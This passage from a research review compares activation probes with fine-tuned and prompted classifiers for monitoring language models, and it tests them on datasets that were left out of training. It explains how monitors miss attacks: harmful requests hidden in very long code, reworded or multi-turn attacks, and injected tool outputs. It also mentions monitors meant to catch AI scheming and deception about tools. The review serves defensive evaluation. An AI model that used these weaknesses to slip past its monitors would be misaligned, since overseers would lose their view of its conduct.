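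2. Fine-tuning adjusts b₁, b₂ and v together, starting from an untrained head, say v = 0. The signal that tells b₂ how to change is proportional to x₂. Since x₂ is 0 in every training example, b₂ stays at 1.
3. The other two numbers move together. Training in very small steps keeps b₁² − v² at its starting value of 1, so v can't grow unless b₁ grows too. Training ends when v·b₁ = 2, with b₁ at about 1.60 and v at about 1.25.
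4. The fine-tuned model is now right on every training example. For the input (0, 1), however, it gives v·b₂ = 1.25 where the correct output is 2. The head has adjusted to a feature that training stretched in one direction only.
5. Stopping early doesn't help, because v climbs from 0 to 1.25 and is never closer to 2 than at the end.

The general proof has the same structure. Fine-tuning changes the features only along directions that occur in the training data. To do well on new directions, where the features haven't changed, the head would have to come close to the ideal head. But a head that starts far from the ideal one has to change a lot to get there, and the features along the training directions then change a lot too, which causes errors on the training directions. So at every point in training, the model makes errors on the training directions, the new ones, or both.

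Kumar and colleagues proposed training the head first and only then fine-tuning everything. In the example the head starts at v = 2, the training error is already zero, and nothing moves. They tested all three methods on ten image datasets with a distribution shift, and these are the average accuracies:

| Method | Same distribution | Shifted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
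| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted datasets. The two exceptions were datasets built to copy the original closely. Fine-tuning reached only 61.3% even when its stopping point and learning rate were chosen on the shifted test data, against 67.1% for linear probing under the same rule. The advantage depends on good pretrained features and a large shift. With a weaker pretrained model, fine-tuning could win on shifted data as well.

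### Does the argument apply to language models?

The clearest support comes from *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024), which tested RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 13 text classification datasets. Training the head before fine-tuning changed the features less than plain fine-tuning did, and gave better results both in and out of distribution. The paper also found a further reason for the smaller change: training the head on its own makes its weights much larger (on one dataset their overall size went from about 0.8 to 31), so a small change in the features is enough to change the output a lot. The paper's theory assumes that the model changes little during training and covers a single pass over the data, so it only approximates how developers train a classifier.

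Fine-tuning can also make a language model's writing worse. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning lowered a model's score on programming languages outside its training distribution from 0.506 to 0.465. This is evidence of the same kind of damage, but on a different task from labelling messages.

On the shifted test in Anthropic's 2025 results, the fully fine-tuned largest model beat every probe on that model and did slightly better than the versions with fewer retrained layers. These results don't show the reversal that Kumar and colleagues found in images. One possible reason is that the training prompts included many kinds of alteration, which leaves fewer directions unseen. Another is that harmful intent may not lie along a single direction in the activations, in which case the probe starts from features that are far from perfect.

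A third possible reason is that Anthropic's classifiers start with a head that is already much closer to a good one. The distortion in the 2022 argument depends on a head that starts out random or at zero. Anthropic's classifiers keep the model's own vocabulary layer, and the model can already answer the question about harm to some extent before any training.

Starting the classification head from good weights is not enough to protect a small model, though. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), Alderete, Betageri and colleagues trained models with 400 million weights on about 29,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. They gave some models a new classification head and kept the vocabulary layer in others. They trained each kind in two ways, by full fine-tuning and by LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to each layer. On test prompts from the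 same source, every trained model beat a prompted model with 8 billion weights.

On synthetic adversarial prompts, every trained model did 8 to 23 percentage points worse than the prompted one. The trained models also labelled 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that look harmful as unsafe, compared with 2% to 3% for the prompted model. Alderete and colleagues suspect that part of this over-flagging comes from the training data, in which 59% of prompts are unsafe.

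So neither LoRA's smaller changes nor a pretrained vocabulary layer kept these classifiers robust. The comparison can't isolate the effect of training, because the prompted model is 20 times larger. But it fits Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' explanation of their own results, that a larger base model performs better on unfamiliar prompts, whatever the score on familiar ones.

### A better probe in 2026

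The probes in the 2025 study used a standard training method. In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published a probe with a training method designed for checking an exchange continuously while the model writes its reply.

Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same 100 harmless tokens, and one then turns harmful. Ordinary training labels those tokens "harmful" in one exchange and "harmless" in the other, so the probe's best prediction for them is a 0.5 probability of harm, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

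One of the team's two changes is logit smoothing. At each position t, the probe averages its raw scores w·x + b over the latest 16 tokens, and training uses this average, z_t, instead of the single token's score. As with the maximum of rolling means, this prevents one stray token from making a harmless exchange look harmful. In use, a running average replaces the 16-token window because it requires storing only one number.

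The other change is a softmax-weighted loss. The probe's loss on an exchange is a weighted sum of its losses at every position, and position t gets the weight

e^(z_t) / (sum of e^(z) over all positions).

Positions where the probe sees harm count for a lot, and positions where it sees none count for almost nothing. Two invented exchanges of 120 positions show the effect:

| Exchange | Loss if all positions count equally | Softmax-weighted loss |
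|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with z = −2 for 100 positions, then z = 3 for 20 | 1.78 | 0.12 |
| Harmless, with z = −2 for 115 positions and z = 3 for 5 | 0.25 | 2.66 |

With equal weights, nearly all of the loss on the harmful exchange comes from its harmless opening, so training would push the probe to flag similar openings. With softmax weights, the opening gets about 3% of the weight, so calling it harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. In the harmless exchange, the five mistaken positions get 87% of the weight, so training strongly corrects them. This is right for a monitor that stops a reply at the first flag.

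Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the probe let the most attacks through with neither change, fewer with either one alone, and the fewest with both. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or much longer windows did worse. They also tried a loss that uses only the highest score so far, and a version that moves gradually towards that loss during training. Both did worse than the smoothed softmax loss. A drawback of the first is that the probe learns from only one position in each exchange.

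About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that used every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, and each probe that used fewer layers did worse.

### The 2026 probe against two fine-tuned classifiers

The team compared this probe with two fine-tuned classifiers, one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, and the other from an internal model about a third of Haiku's size. The training data were nearly the same, except in two ways. The team trained the probe on only about a quarter of the exchanges prepared for the fine-tuned classifiers, because adding more didn't improve it. They also labeled the probe's exchanges with scores from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 instead of the original yes-or-no labels, though the yes-or-no labels worked about as well.

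The team tested the classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers, none of whom had contributed to the training data, tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point in the reply. The probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller classifier and almost as few as the one built on Haiku 4.5.

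The probe also flagged more harmless science requests, which weakens the result because the three classifiers have equal false positive rates only on WildChat, a set of general conversations. A company with many biologists among its users would have to raise the probe's threshold to match the Haiku classifier's false positive rate on their requests, and the probe would then miss more attacks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues don't say how large the difference is. They also cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so the test doesn't cover very long conversations.

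The probe's improvement between the two studies is hard to estimate because the models, attacks and scoring all changed. In 2025 the probe ranked between classifiers costing 2% and 9% as much as the served model, but the 2026 study doesn't give the cost of Haiku 4.5 relative to Claude Sonnet 4.

### Tests on attacks aimed at something else

In both studies, Anthropic tested its own classifiers on its own models with data that outsiders can't inspect. The attacks are a more serious limitation, because the red-teamers in the 2025 study were attacking Claude 3.5 models without knowing about the probes or having access to them, and the 2026 comparison also reused a fixed collection of attacks. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes could be relatively weaker under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model under attack.

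Fixed attacks may also favour the probe. If red-teamers developed the attacks against a system guarded by a fine-tuned text classifier, the ones that survived are those that such classifiers miss. Nobody was trying to evade the probe, so it would face an easier test than a fine-tuned classifier.

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a post about its 2026 system, describes a probe that screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The probe has not replaced Anthropic's fine-tuned classifier. Red-teamers attacked the combined system, so their results can't show how the probe would have done alone.

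There is one independent comparison with a similar design, *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026). Guan, Chen and Pan trained probes on Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B as a text classifier with LoRA. They trained both on the same public dataset of prompts and replies, then tested them on replies that Qwen2.5-32B wrote. On complete replies, the four probes had AUROCs between 0.965 and 0.982, and the fine-tuned classifier had 0.995.

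The difference is larger at a working threshold. Guan and colleagues set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate on separate data. The probe with rolling averages and the fine-tuned classifier then each caught 92.8% of the unsafe replies, but the probe flagged 6.8% of the safe ones and the classifier only 0.2%. The classifier did better even though the probe used a model more than four times as large.

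The order reversed when the monitors had to judge replies while the model was still writing them. The rolling probe caught 91.3% of unsafe replies and raised a false alarm on 1.7% of safe ones. The fine-tuned classifier caught 57.5%, with false alarms on 16.3%. This is probably a weakness of this classifier on unfinished text rather than of text classifiers in general, because Qwen3Guard-Stream, a published guard model that the team used without further training, caught 94.8% with false alarms on 5.8%. It also usually raised its first alarm earlier than the probe.

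## How much accuracy is lost when a whole dataset is left out of training?

Anthropic and Guan and colleagues each trained on data from one project or one public dataset, so we can't tell from their results how much of a probe's accuracy comes from detecting harm and how much from recognizing the source. Fomin measured the effect of the source by testing probes on whole collections left out of training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.996 when training included every collection to 0.912 when it excluded the test collection.

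Ordinary cross-validation mixes all the prompts, splits them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this with each part as the test set. The training data therefore includes many prompts from the same dataset as each test prompt. Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) instead trains on every dataset but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

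Fomin's benchmark contains about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The prompts include plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its refusals), attempts to extract a secret password, and indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions inside material the model processes for a user, such as an email. The rest are harmless. One dataset has only 114 prompts, so Fomin merged it with a similar one and ran 17 rounds.

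Eleven of the 17 datasets carry only one label, so a classifier could get about 90% of prompts right in cross-validation by recognising which dataset each prompt came from and giving that dataset's more common label, without any information about harm. This would not work under LODO, because the test prompts come from a dataset that was left out of training.

| Model under the probe | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, LODO | Gap in points |
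|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The gaps are Fomin's own. The rounded scores for the smallest model imply 16.9.)

Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.910 under LODO, no better than Llama-3.1-8B, although it is almost nine times as large.

Even the LODO scores are probably a little too high. Fomin chose the layer and token position for each model that were most accurate on the left-out datasets, which a developer facing new traffic can't do. About a tenth of the prompts appear word for word in more than one of the harmless collections, so the training data still contain some of the test prompts.

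### The loss varies widely between datasets

For each of six datasets, Fomin compared the Llama-3.1-8B probe's accuracy in two cases. In the first, the probe was trained on data from the same source and tested on the dataset's official test prompts. In the second, the whole dataset was left out of training.

| Dataset | Accuracy with the source in training | Accuracy with the source left out |
|---|---|---|
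| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (company emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (injections and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (attacks and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so a difference of a point or two means little.

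The most surprising results come from changing the model. InjecAgent is a set of 1,054 conversations in which a software tool returns text containing a malicious instruction. When this set was left out of training, the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 98.9% of the conversations and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none. Probes on Llama-3.3-70B caught 28.7% at layer 50 and 64.8% at the last layer.

Small design choices, such as which token's activation the probe reads, matter almost as much. On LLMail, a collection of emails with injected instructions, the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 71.4% when it read the activation at the end of the user's message, and 29.1% when it read the activation four tokens later, just before the model starts its reply. On HarmBench the later position did better, catching 65.0% against 42.8%. A developer could not see any of this from cross-validation scores alone, because those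 scores are close to perfect for every model.

These accuracies all use a threshold of 0.5, and some of the low ones may come from scores shifting together rather than from poor ranking. But the ranking was also poor on BIPIA, another set of indirect injections, where the AUROC was only 0.655.

LODO can still be too easy a test when two datasets resemble each other. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of plainly harmful requests, so when Fomin left one out, the probe still trained on similar requests from the other. Leaving out both cut the probe's accuracy on them from 71.1% to 44.6%. Accuracy on jailbreaks and indirect injections fell by only about one percentage point when Fomin left out their whole category, perhaps because training on one dataset in those categories helped less with the others.

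### Dataset identity as a cause

Activations contain a lot of information about which dataset a text came from. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify a prompt's dataset from the layer-31 activations of Llama-3.1-8B, and it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets.

To find out whether the probes use this information, Fomin trained a probe on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any one text. Each number, called a feature, often matches a recognisable topic or style. Fomin then measured how much of its weight each feature kept when a dataset was left out of training. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 lost more than half of their weight, and Fomin calls these shortcuts. One kept only 3% of its weight when Jayavibhav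 was left out. On Gemma-3-27B, 22 of the top 50 were shortcuts. The share depends on the cut-off, and on Llama-3.1-8B it ranges from 14% to 56% of the top features for cut-offs between 30% and 70%.

When Fomin removed the 14 Llama shortcuts, the average AUROC changed by only 0.1 points because other features compensated. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these particular features cause the gap. Seven standard remedies also failed to close it.

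| Remedy | Change under LODO, in points |
|---|---|
| Train the probe against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions in the activations that best separate the datasets | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
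| Balance harmful and harmless prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Set 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma-3-27B only) | +0.7 |

The small gain from the first remedy varied between runs. Fomin tuned the methods only moderately, so a better version of one of them might work.

Deleting the 16 directions that separate the datasets raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4, while deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Those 16 directions must therefore also carry information about harm, which suggests why the problem is hard. Every prompt in Mosscap begins with the same instruction to guard a secret password, and every prompt is an attack. Nothing in those data distinguishes a conversation that involves a password from an attack, and reweighting the prompts can't add the missing harmless conversations about passwords.

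### Probes that learn phrasing and trigger words

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used much narrower training data and showed more clearly that a probe can learn something other than harm. In *False Sense of Security*, they trained each probe on one harmful dataset and one harmless one, using the activation of the last token at the last layer. Accuracy on new prompts from the same datasets was above 98%. On datasets left out of training, a Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on Alpaca (harmless instructions) and ForbiddenQuestions (harmful questions) labelled 94.2% of another harmless collection correctly, but caught only 7.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 15.2% of those in AdvBench.

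That probe classified nearly all the new data as harmless. This is likely because its harmless training examples were mostly instructions and its harmful ones mostly questions, while HarmBench and AdvBench consist largely of instructions.

Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether the probes rely on phrasing. GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in attack prompts with similar-sounding harmless ones but kept the grammar, so that "launder money" became "launder clothes". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless texts. When GPT-4o paraphrased the same texts to change their structure, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, the false positive rate was 40% to 80%.

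This is strong evidence that those probes respond to phrasing, but weaker evidence about probes in general. Some of the altered texts are odd sentences that no user would write, and the team paraphrased only the harmless versions, so the test doesn't measure how often a harmful request in new words gets past the probes. The team also points out that a simple word-counting classifier did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, though that may only mean the familiar data were easy.

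More varied training data helps a good deal. Fomin's probe and the probes in *False Sense of Security* all used the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, but Fomin's trained on 16 datasets and the others on two each. Fomin's probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench, while the others caught 15% and 42%, depending on which harmful dataset they trained on. On HarmBench, Fomin's probe caught only 42.8%, though this was still more than the 7.5% and 29.0% the others caught.

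In the same study, Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models correctly classified at least 96.5% of prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench when simply asked whether each prompt was safe. So the models could recognise harm that probes on their activations missed. The team didn't report how the prompted models did on XSTest or the altered texts, so they may have trouble with hard negatives too.

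### The probe against published classifiers

Fomin compared the LODO probe on Llama-3.1-8B with four published text classifiers and with Llama-3.1-8B itself as a prompted judge. Meta's PromptGuard 2 and the classifiers from ProtectAI and Deepset detect jailbreaks and injections, while LlamaGuard detects harmful content. In three of the comparisons, Fomin set the probe's threshold to match the other detector's false positive rate on harmless prompts. The figures are the percentages of attacks caught.

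| Classifier | FPR | Plainly harmful | Jailbreak | Indirect injection | Injected tool output | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 | not tested | 100.0 |
| Probe | 0.4 | 45.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 24.3 | 11.5 |
| LlamaGuard | 3.0 | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 | not tested | 15.2 |
| Probe | 3.0 | 63.9 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 87.9 | 54.1 |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 85.8 | 60.0 | 7.1 | 21.5 | 31.8 |
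| Probe | 4.4 | 67.0 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 94.5 | 63.4 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 73.6 | 8.0 | not given | 100.0 |
| Deepset v2 | 82.4 | 99.8 | 96.6 | over 99.9 | not given | 100.0 |

LlamaGuard leads by 33 points on plainly harmful requests and the probe leads by the same margin on indirect injection. Deepset's classifier flags almost everything, including most harmless prompts.

At a 0.4% false positive rate, which is closer to what a company could tolerate on all its traffic, PromptGuard 2 detects more than the probe in three of the four categories they share. Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside*, a post by Fomin's employer, instead compares the probe at false positive rates of 3.7% and 6.8% with PromptGuard 2 at 0.4%. The probe appears better on jailbreaks and indirect injection there only because its threshold is much looser. The post also describes prompting as worse than probing in every category,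 although in its own table the prompted model catches 85.2% of plainly harmful requests and the probe at most 69.7%.

Zenity Labs belongs to a company that sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in the result. But it has published the code and the benchmark, and it says the probe has too high a false positive rate to be used on its own.

### Is the comparison fair?

The probe had a large advantage because it was trained on 16 datasets that share a benchmark, and a definition of "malicious", with the test dataset. Fomin ran the text classifiers as published, without retraining them on those datasets. LlamaGuard did poorly on injections and ProtectAI scored zero on harmful requests largely because their makers built them to detect other things. A fair test of the methods would fine-tune a text classifier 17 times, leaving out a different dataset each time. Fomin didn't do this,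 and it would take a lot of compute.

The published classifiers may have their own unfair advantage if they trained on some of the test data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) reports a clear case among 15 published detectors tested on BIPIA and on the outputs of software tools from AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. At a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the BIPIA injections and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its public training data contain 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs.

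The detectors' ranking on BIPIA was almost unrelated to their ranking on AgentDojo (rank correlation 0.01, where 1 means identical order). The best detector on AgentDojo, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of attacks there and 37.7% on BIPIA. Its training data overlap with neither benchmark but include texts in the style of agent traffic. Liu concludes that the form of the training texts matters more than the attacks in them. PIGuard had trained on most of InjecAgent's attacks as short prompts, but when Liu placed the attacks inside tool outputs, it caught 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of the others. So fine-tuned text classifiers can depend on the source of their data as heavily as probes do.

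Fomin left PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard out of the tool-output category because they can't process descriptions of tools. Liu gave the detectors only the text that the tool returned, and the larger version of PromptGuard 2 caught 69.4% of AgentDojo injections at a 1% false positive rate. So a text classifier doesn't always need the tool descriptions to detect injections.

### Changing the judge's instructions

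In Fomin's main comparison, the prompted judge scored only 7.1% on indirect injection, using one set of instructions. Fomin tried three other sets, again with Llama-3.1-8B, on a mix of about 10,000 indirect injections and harmless prompts.

| Instructions to the judge | Injections caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Short request to label the text safe or unsafe | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names indirect injection as the threat | 23.5% | 0.5% |
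| Includes three labelled examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Asks the model to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |
| Probe, for comparison | 68.2% | 3.4% |

Instructions that named the threat more than doubled the detection rate and reduced false alarms, so the short instructions in the main comparison were weak. With three examples, the judge is still 22 points behind the probe at about the same false positive rate. The security-analyst version flags 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails, which makes it useless for screening email. Fomin also asked the model to write out its reasoning, but on adversarial prompts its answer always ended before it reached a verdict.

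Fomin's judge writes out its answer, so each wording of its instructions gives one fixed trade-off between missed attacks and false positives. Liu used the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, but compared the probabilities of two answers, as McKenzie and colleagues did. Liu gave the model the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. At a 1% false positive rate, this judge caught 55.3% of AgentDojo injections and 78.3% of InjecAgent attacks that Liu had placed in a simulated shop's product records. It caught only 8.3% on BIPIA, where many attacks ask for something harmless but irrelevant, or only change the form of the answer. The attacks a judge can catch depend on how its question is worded, so a developer would have to know the likely attacks to word it well.

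### Fine-tuned classifiers on failures missing from their training data

No published study has run a full LODO evaluation of fine-tuned classifiers on Fomin's benchmark. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on a related task, detecting bad behaviour by the AI model itself as well as by its users. Commercial guard models have trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find test data that differs from it. The team therefore fine-tuned their own guard models, from Gemma-2-9B and other models, on about 85,000 labelled conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure.

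They set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The Gemma classifier then caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations. On the seven unfamiliar kinds its results ranged from 82.7%, for replies that try to control the user, to zero, for insecure computer code. It caught 46.3% of jailbreaks and under 3% of two kinds of deception about software tools. The mean over the seven is 31%. (The team's headline figure of 39% also counts the familiar unsafe conversations.)

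Feng and colleagues improved this by adding a detector that measures how unusual a conversation is. One version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a conversation's activations are from the training average, scaled by how much the training activations vary in each direction. Combined with a measure of how low a probability a language model assigns to the text, it raised the mean over the seven from 31% to 39%. A classifier with 1.5 billion weights and such a detector did at least as well as one with 32 billion weights and no detector.

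The drawback of flagging unusual conversations is that they are often harmless. When safe conversations were translated into Swahili, the version with Mahalanobis distance alone flagged 98.4% of them. Adding 20 of these conversations to the detector's reference data reduced this to 7.6%, with no loss of detection elsewhere. A company can easily do that for a language it knows about, but each new kind of harmless traffic would cause many false alarms until examples of it were added.

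Training on more kinds of failure was less reliable. When the team trained on six of the seven unfamiliar kinds and tested on the one left out, detection of hidden tool use and scheming improved a lot. For most of the others, detection was about the same as combining everything caught by separate classifiers, each trained on one extra kind.

### A task where probes transfer better

Probes have the advantage on unfamiliar data in at least one other task, telling machine-written text from human writing. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) used 16 datasets that differ in subject, language, the model that wrote the text, or the writing task. For each dataset they trained a linear probe on every layer of Llama-3-8B and averaged the layers' scores. They compared this method with published detectors and with RoBERTa-base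 fine-tuned on the same 1,500 examples.

The probes' mean AUROC fell from 0.97 on familiar data to 0.93 when Quaremba and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on others from the same benchmark. RoBERTa's fell from 0.92 to 0.84. The probes beat the strongest other detector on all 16 datasets, by 0.4 to 12 points, and reached nearly their best score on familiar data with 10 to 100 training examples. The team also found that probes trained on different datasets had learned similar directions in the activations, which would explain why they transfer.

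This doesn't contradict the LODO results, because the tasks differ in what counts as a shortcut. Machine-written text differs from human writing mainly in style, so style is roughly what a probe should learn. In misuse detection, style often indicates which dataset a text came from, so a probe that learns it does worse on datasets left out of training. Some of the probes' lead here may also come from model size, since they used activations from a model with 8 billion weights, many times more than RoBERTa-base has.

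## Which kinds of shift hurt probes, and which hurt prompted models?

Leaving out a whole dataset changes the subject, format and source of the texts at once, so Fomin's results can't show which change hurt performance. Kramár and colleagues tested probes and prompted models on nine test sets that come closer to separating the causes. The probes that average over tokens failed on very long inputs, as did the smallest prompted model. The team's chosen probe missed conversations that turn malicious, and attacks that a language model had reworded, more often than the best prompted model did. That prompted model made more errors than the probe on published jailbreaks and on harmless questions about security.

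The study, from Google DeepMind, covers requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. It compares probes with prompted models but includes no fine-tuned text classifier. The team writes that its findings informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. Google seems to have kept using probes. According to thezvi's blog post *Gemini 4 Argon*, the safety report for that newer Google model lists "introspection probes" among its defences, along with prompted classifiers, fine-tuned classifiers and simple text-matching rules. The report gives few details of any of them, which thezvi attributes to trade secrecy.

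### The training data and the test sets

The training set is small, with 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 ordinary harmless messages and 41 conversations that turn into attacks. Kramár and colleagues state that it also included hard negatives, although their list of sizes has no separate entry for them.

Kramár and colleagues then trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points, kept the one with the lowest error on validation data, and set its threshold on the same data. The validation data contain only short attacks and ordinary messages. None of those ordinary messages is about coding, while all the ordinary messages in the test set are coding requests. Neither the training nor the validation data include long prompts, jailbreaks or reworded attacks. They describe every test set as shifted, but the only difference they name for the short attacks is that the prompts are new,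 so that is probably the mildest shift.

The main probes read activations from the model's middle layer. They pool these with ten attention heads, each with its own weight vectors q and v, and add up the results. The prompted classifiers are Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash Lite, from largest to smallest, all given the same instructions. The team wrote eight other versions of the instructions, but none beat the original on both false alarms and missed attacks. Each version that reduced one kind of error increased the other by a roughly constant amount. Fomin found that wording had much larger effects, but tested a far smaller model on indirect injections. The Gemini wording test used only short prompts, so better instructions might still help on the other shifts.

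The "selected probe" in the table is the one the team used for its further experiments. All figures are percentages.

| Test set | Prompted Flash | Prompted Pro | Prompted Flash Lite | Selected probe | Attention probe | Mean linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.05 |
| Very long coding requests | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.23 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
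| Short hard negatives | 14.09 | 6.71 | 25.50 | 6.71 | 10.07 | 11.41 |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | 19.67 | 13.11 | 14.75 | 11.48 | 3.28 | 8.20 |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.58 | 16.01 | 11.37 | 8.58 | 9.98 | 13.69 |
| Very long attacks | 6.06 | 13.42 | 55.41 | 3.03 | 87.88 | 99.13 |
| Multi-turn attacks | 13.51 | 20.85 | 27.41 | 26.25 | 35.91 | 63.32 |
| Published jailbreaks | 8.74 | 10.64 | 10.64 | 2.41 | 2.40 | 70.48 |
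| Reworded attacks | 20.65 | 33.87 | 41.76 | 42.46 | 43.39 | 47.56 |

Several of these sets are smaller than they look. The reported rates are consistent with 231 very long attacks and 259 multi-turn attacks, while the appendix lists 1,718 and 320. The rates are also consistent with 149 short hard negatives and 61 multi-turn ones. With only 61, a single harmless conversation changes the multi-turn false positive rate by 1.6 percentage points.

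### Very long inputs

The team built each very long attack by surrounding a harmful request with code from public repositories. It built very long harmless prompts in a similar way from ordinary coding requests, so a large amount of code doesn't indicate whether a prompt is harmful.

The mean linear probe missed 99.1% of these attacks and the attention probe 87.9%. Both were trained only on short prompts. The earlier example of a 20-token harmful sentence shows why averaging fails. In a 1,000-token message the sentence raised the mean from −2 to −1.9, but in a 900,000-token message it raises it only to −1.9999. No threshold could detect that change, because harmless messages differ from each other by far more. Attention only delays this failure until messages get longer. With the same 100-to-1 weighting as before, the message's value at 900,000 tokens is about −1.99.

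The selected probe takes the maximum of rolling means, with attention weights inside each ten-token window. For the window ending at token t, each head computes

v̄_t = (sum of α_j·v_j) / (sum of α_j), for j from t − 9 to t,

where v_j is the value the head gives to token j and α_j is the attention weight of that token. Both sums cover only the ten tokens in the window, so the other 899,990 can't dilute the result. A window inside the harmful sentence gives 3 whether the message has 1,000 tokens or 900,000. With this pooling the share of very long attacks missed falls to 3.0%.

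The drawback of taking a maximum is that a longer prompt has more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose each window in harmless code has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. A 10,000-token prompt would then raise a false alarm 1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. The probes in the study differ widely on this:

| How the probe combines tokens | Very long attacks missed | Very long harmless prompts flagged |
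|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention within windows, then the maximum (selected probe) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Linear probe with a running average, then the maximum | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Highest single token for each head | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Highest single token for each head, with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Attention in training, highest single token in use | 0.0% | 43.97% |
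| Attention over the whole prompt, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% |

Three of these probes missed at most one in 200 very long attacks but flagged between 8% and 82% of very long harmless prompts, so they would be useless on a coding product. Averaging over a short window seems to keep the selected probe usable. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged none of the very long harmless prompts and missed most of the very long attacks, which contradicts their statement that it flags too much on long inputs.

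The last row of the table shows that a developer can also fix an ordinary attention probe by training it on long prompts, but this cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts alone. Training needs the activation of every token. If a model computes 8,192 numbers per token, as Llama-3.3-70B does, one layer's activations for a single 900,000-token prompt take up about 15 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The full set did not fit in the memory of Google's AI chips, so the team had to keep moving data in and out during training.

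Adding some long prompts to the validation data may be an option that takes less computation, since it would require running the model on them but not training on them. Of the 100 attention probes that the team trained on short prompts, the one that did best on the test sets had an overall weighted error of 1.8%, against 3.5% for the one the team picked using validation data. Some starting points therefore produced a probe that generalised much better than others, but the team could not identify it because the validation data contained no long prompts. The real gain would be smaller than this difference, because picking the best of 100 probes by test score makes its error look lower than it is.

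AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, found a design that also did well on very long prompts, missing 4.8% of attacks and flagging 1.7% of harmless prompts. But the search used some long prompts to score candidate designs, so this isn't a clean test of generalising from short prompts to long ones.

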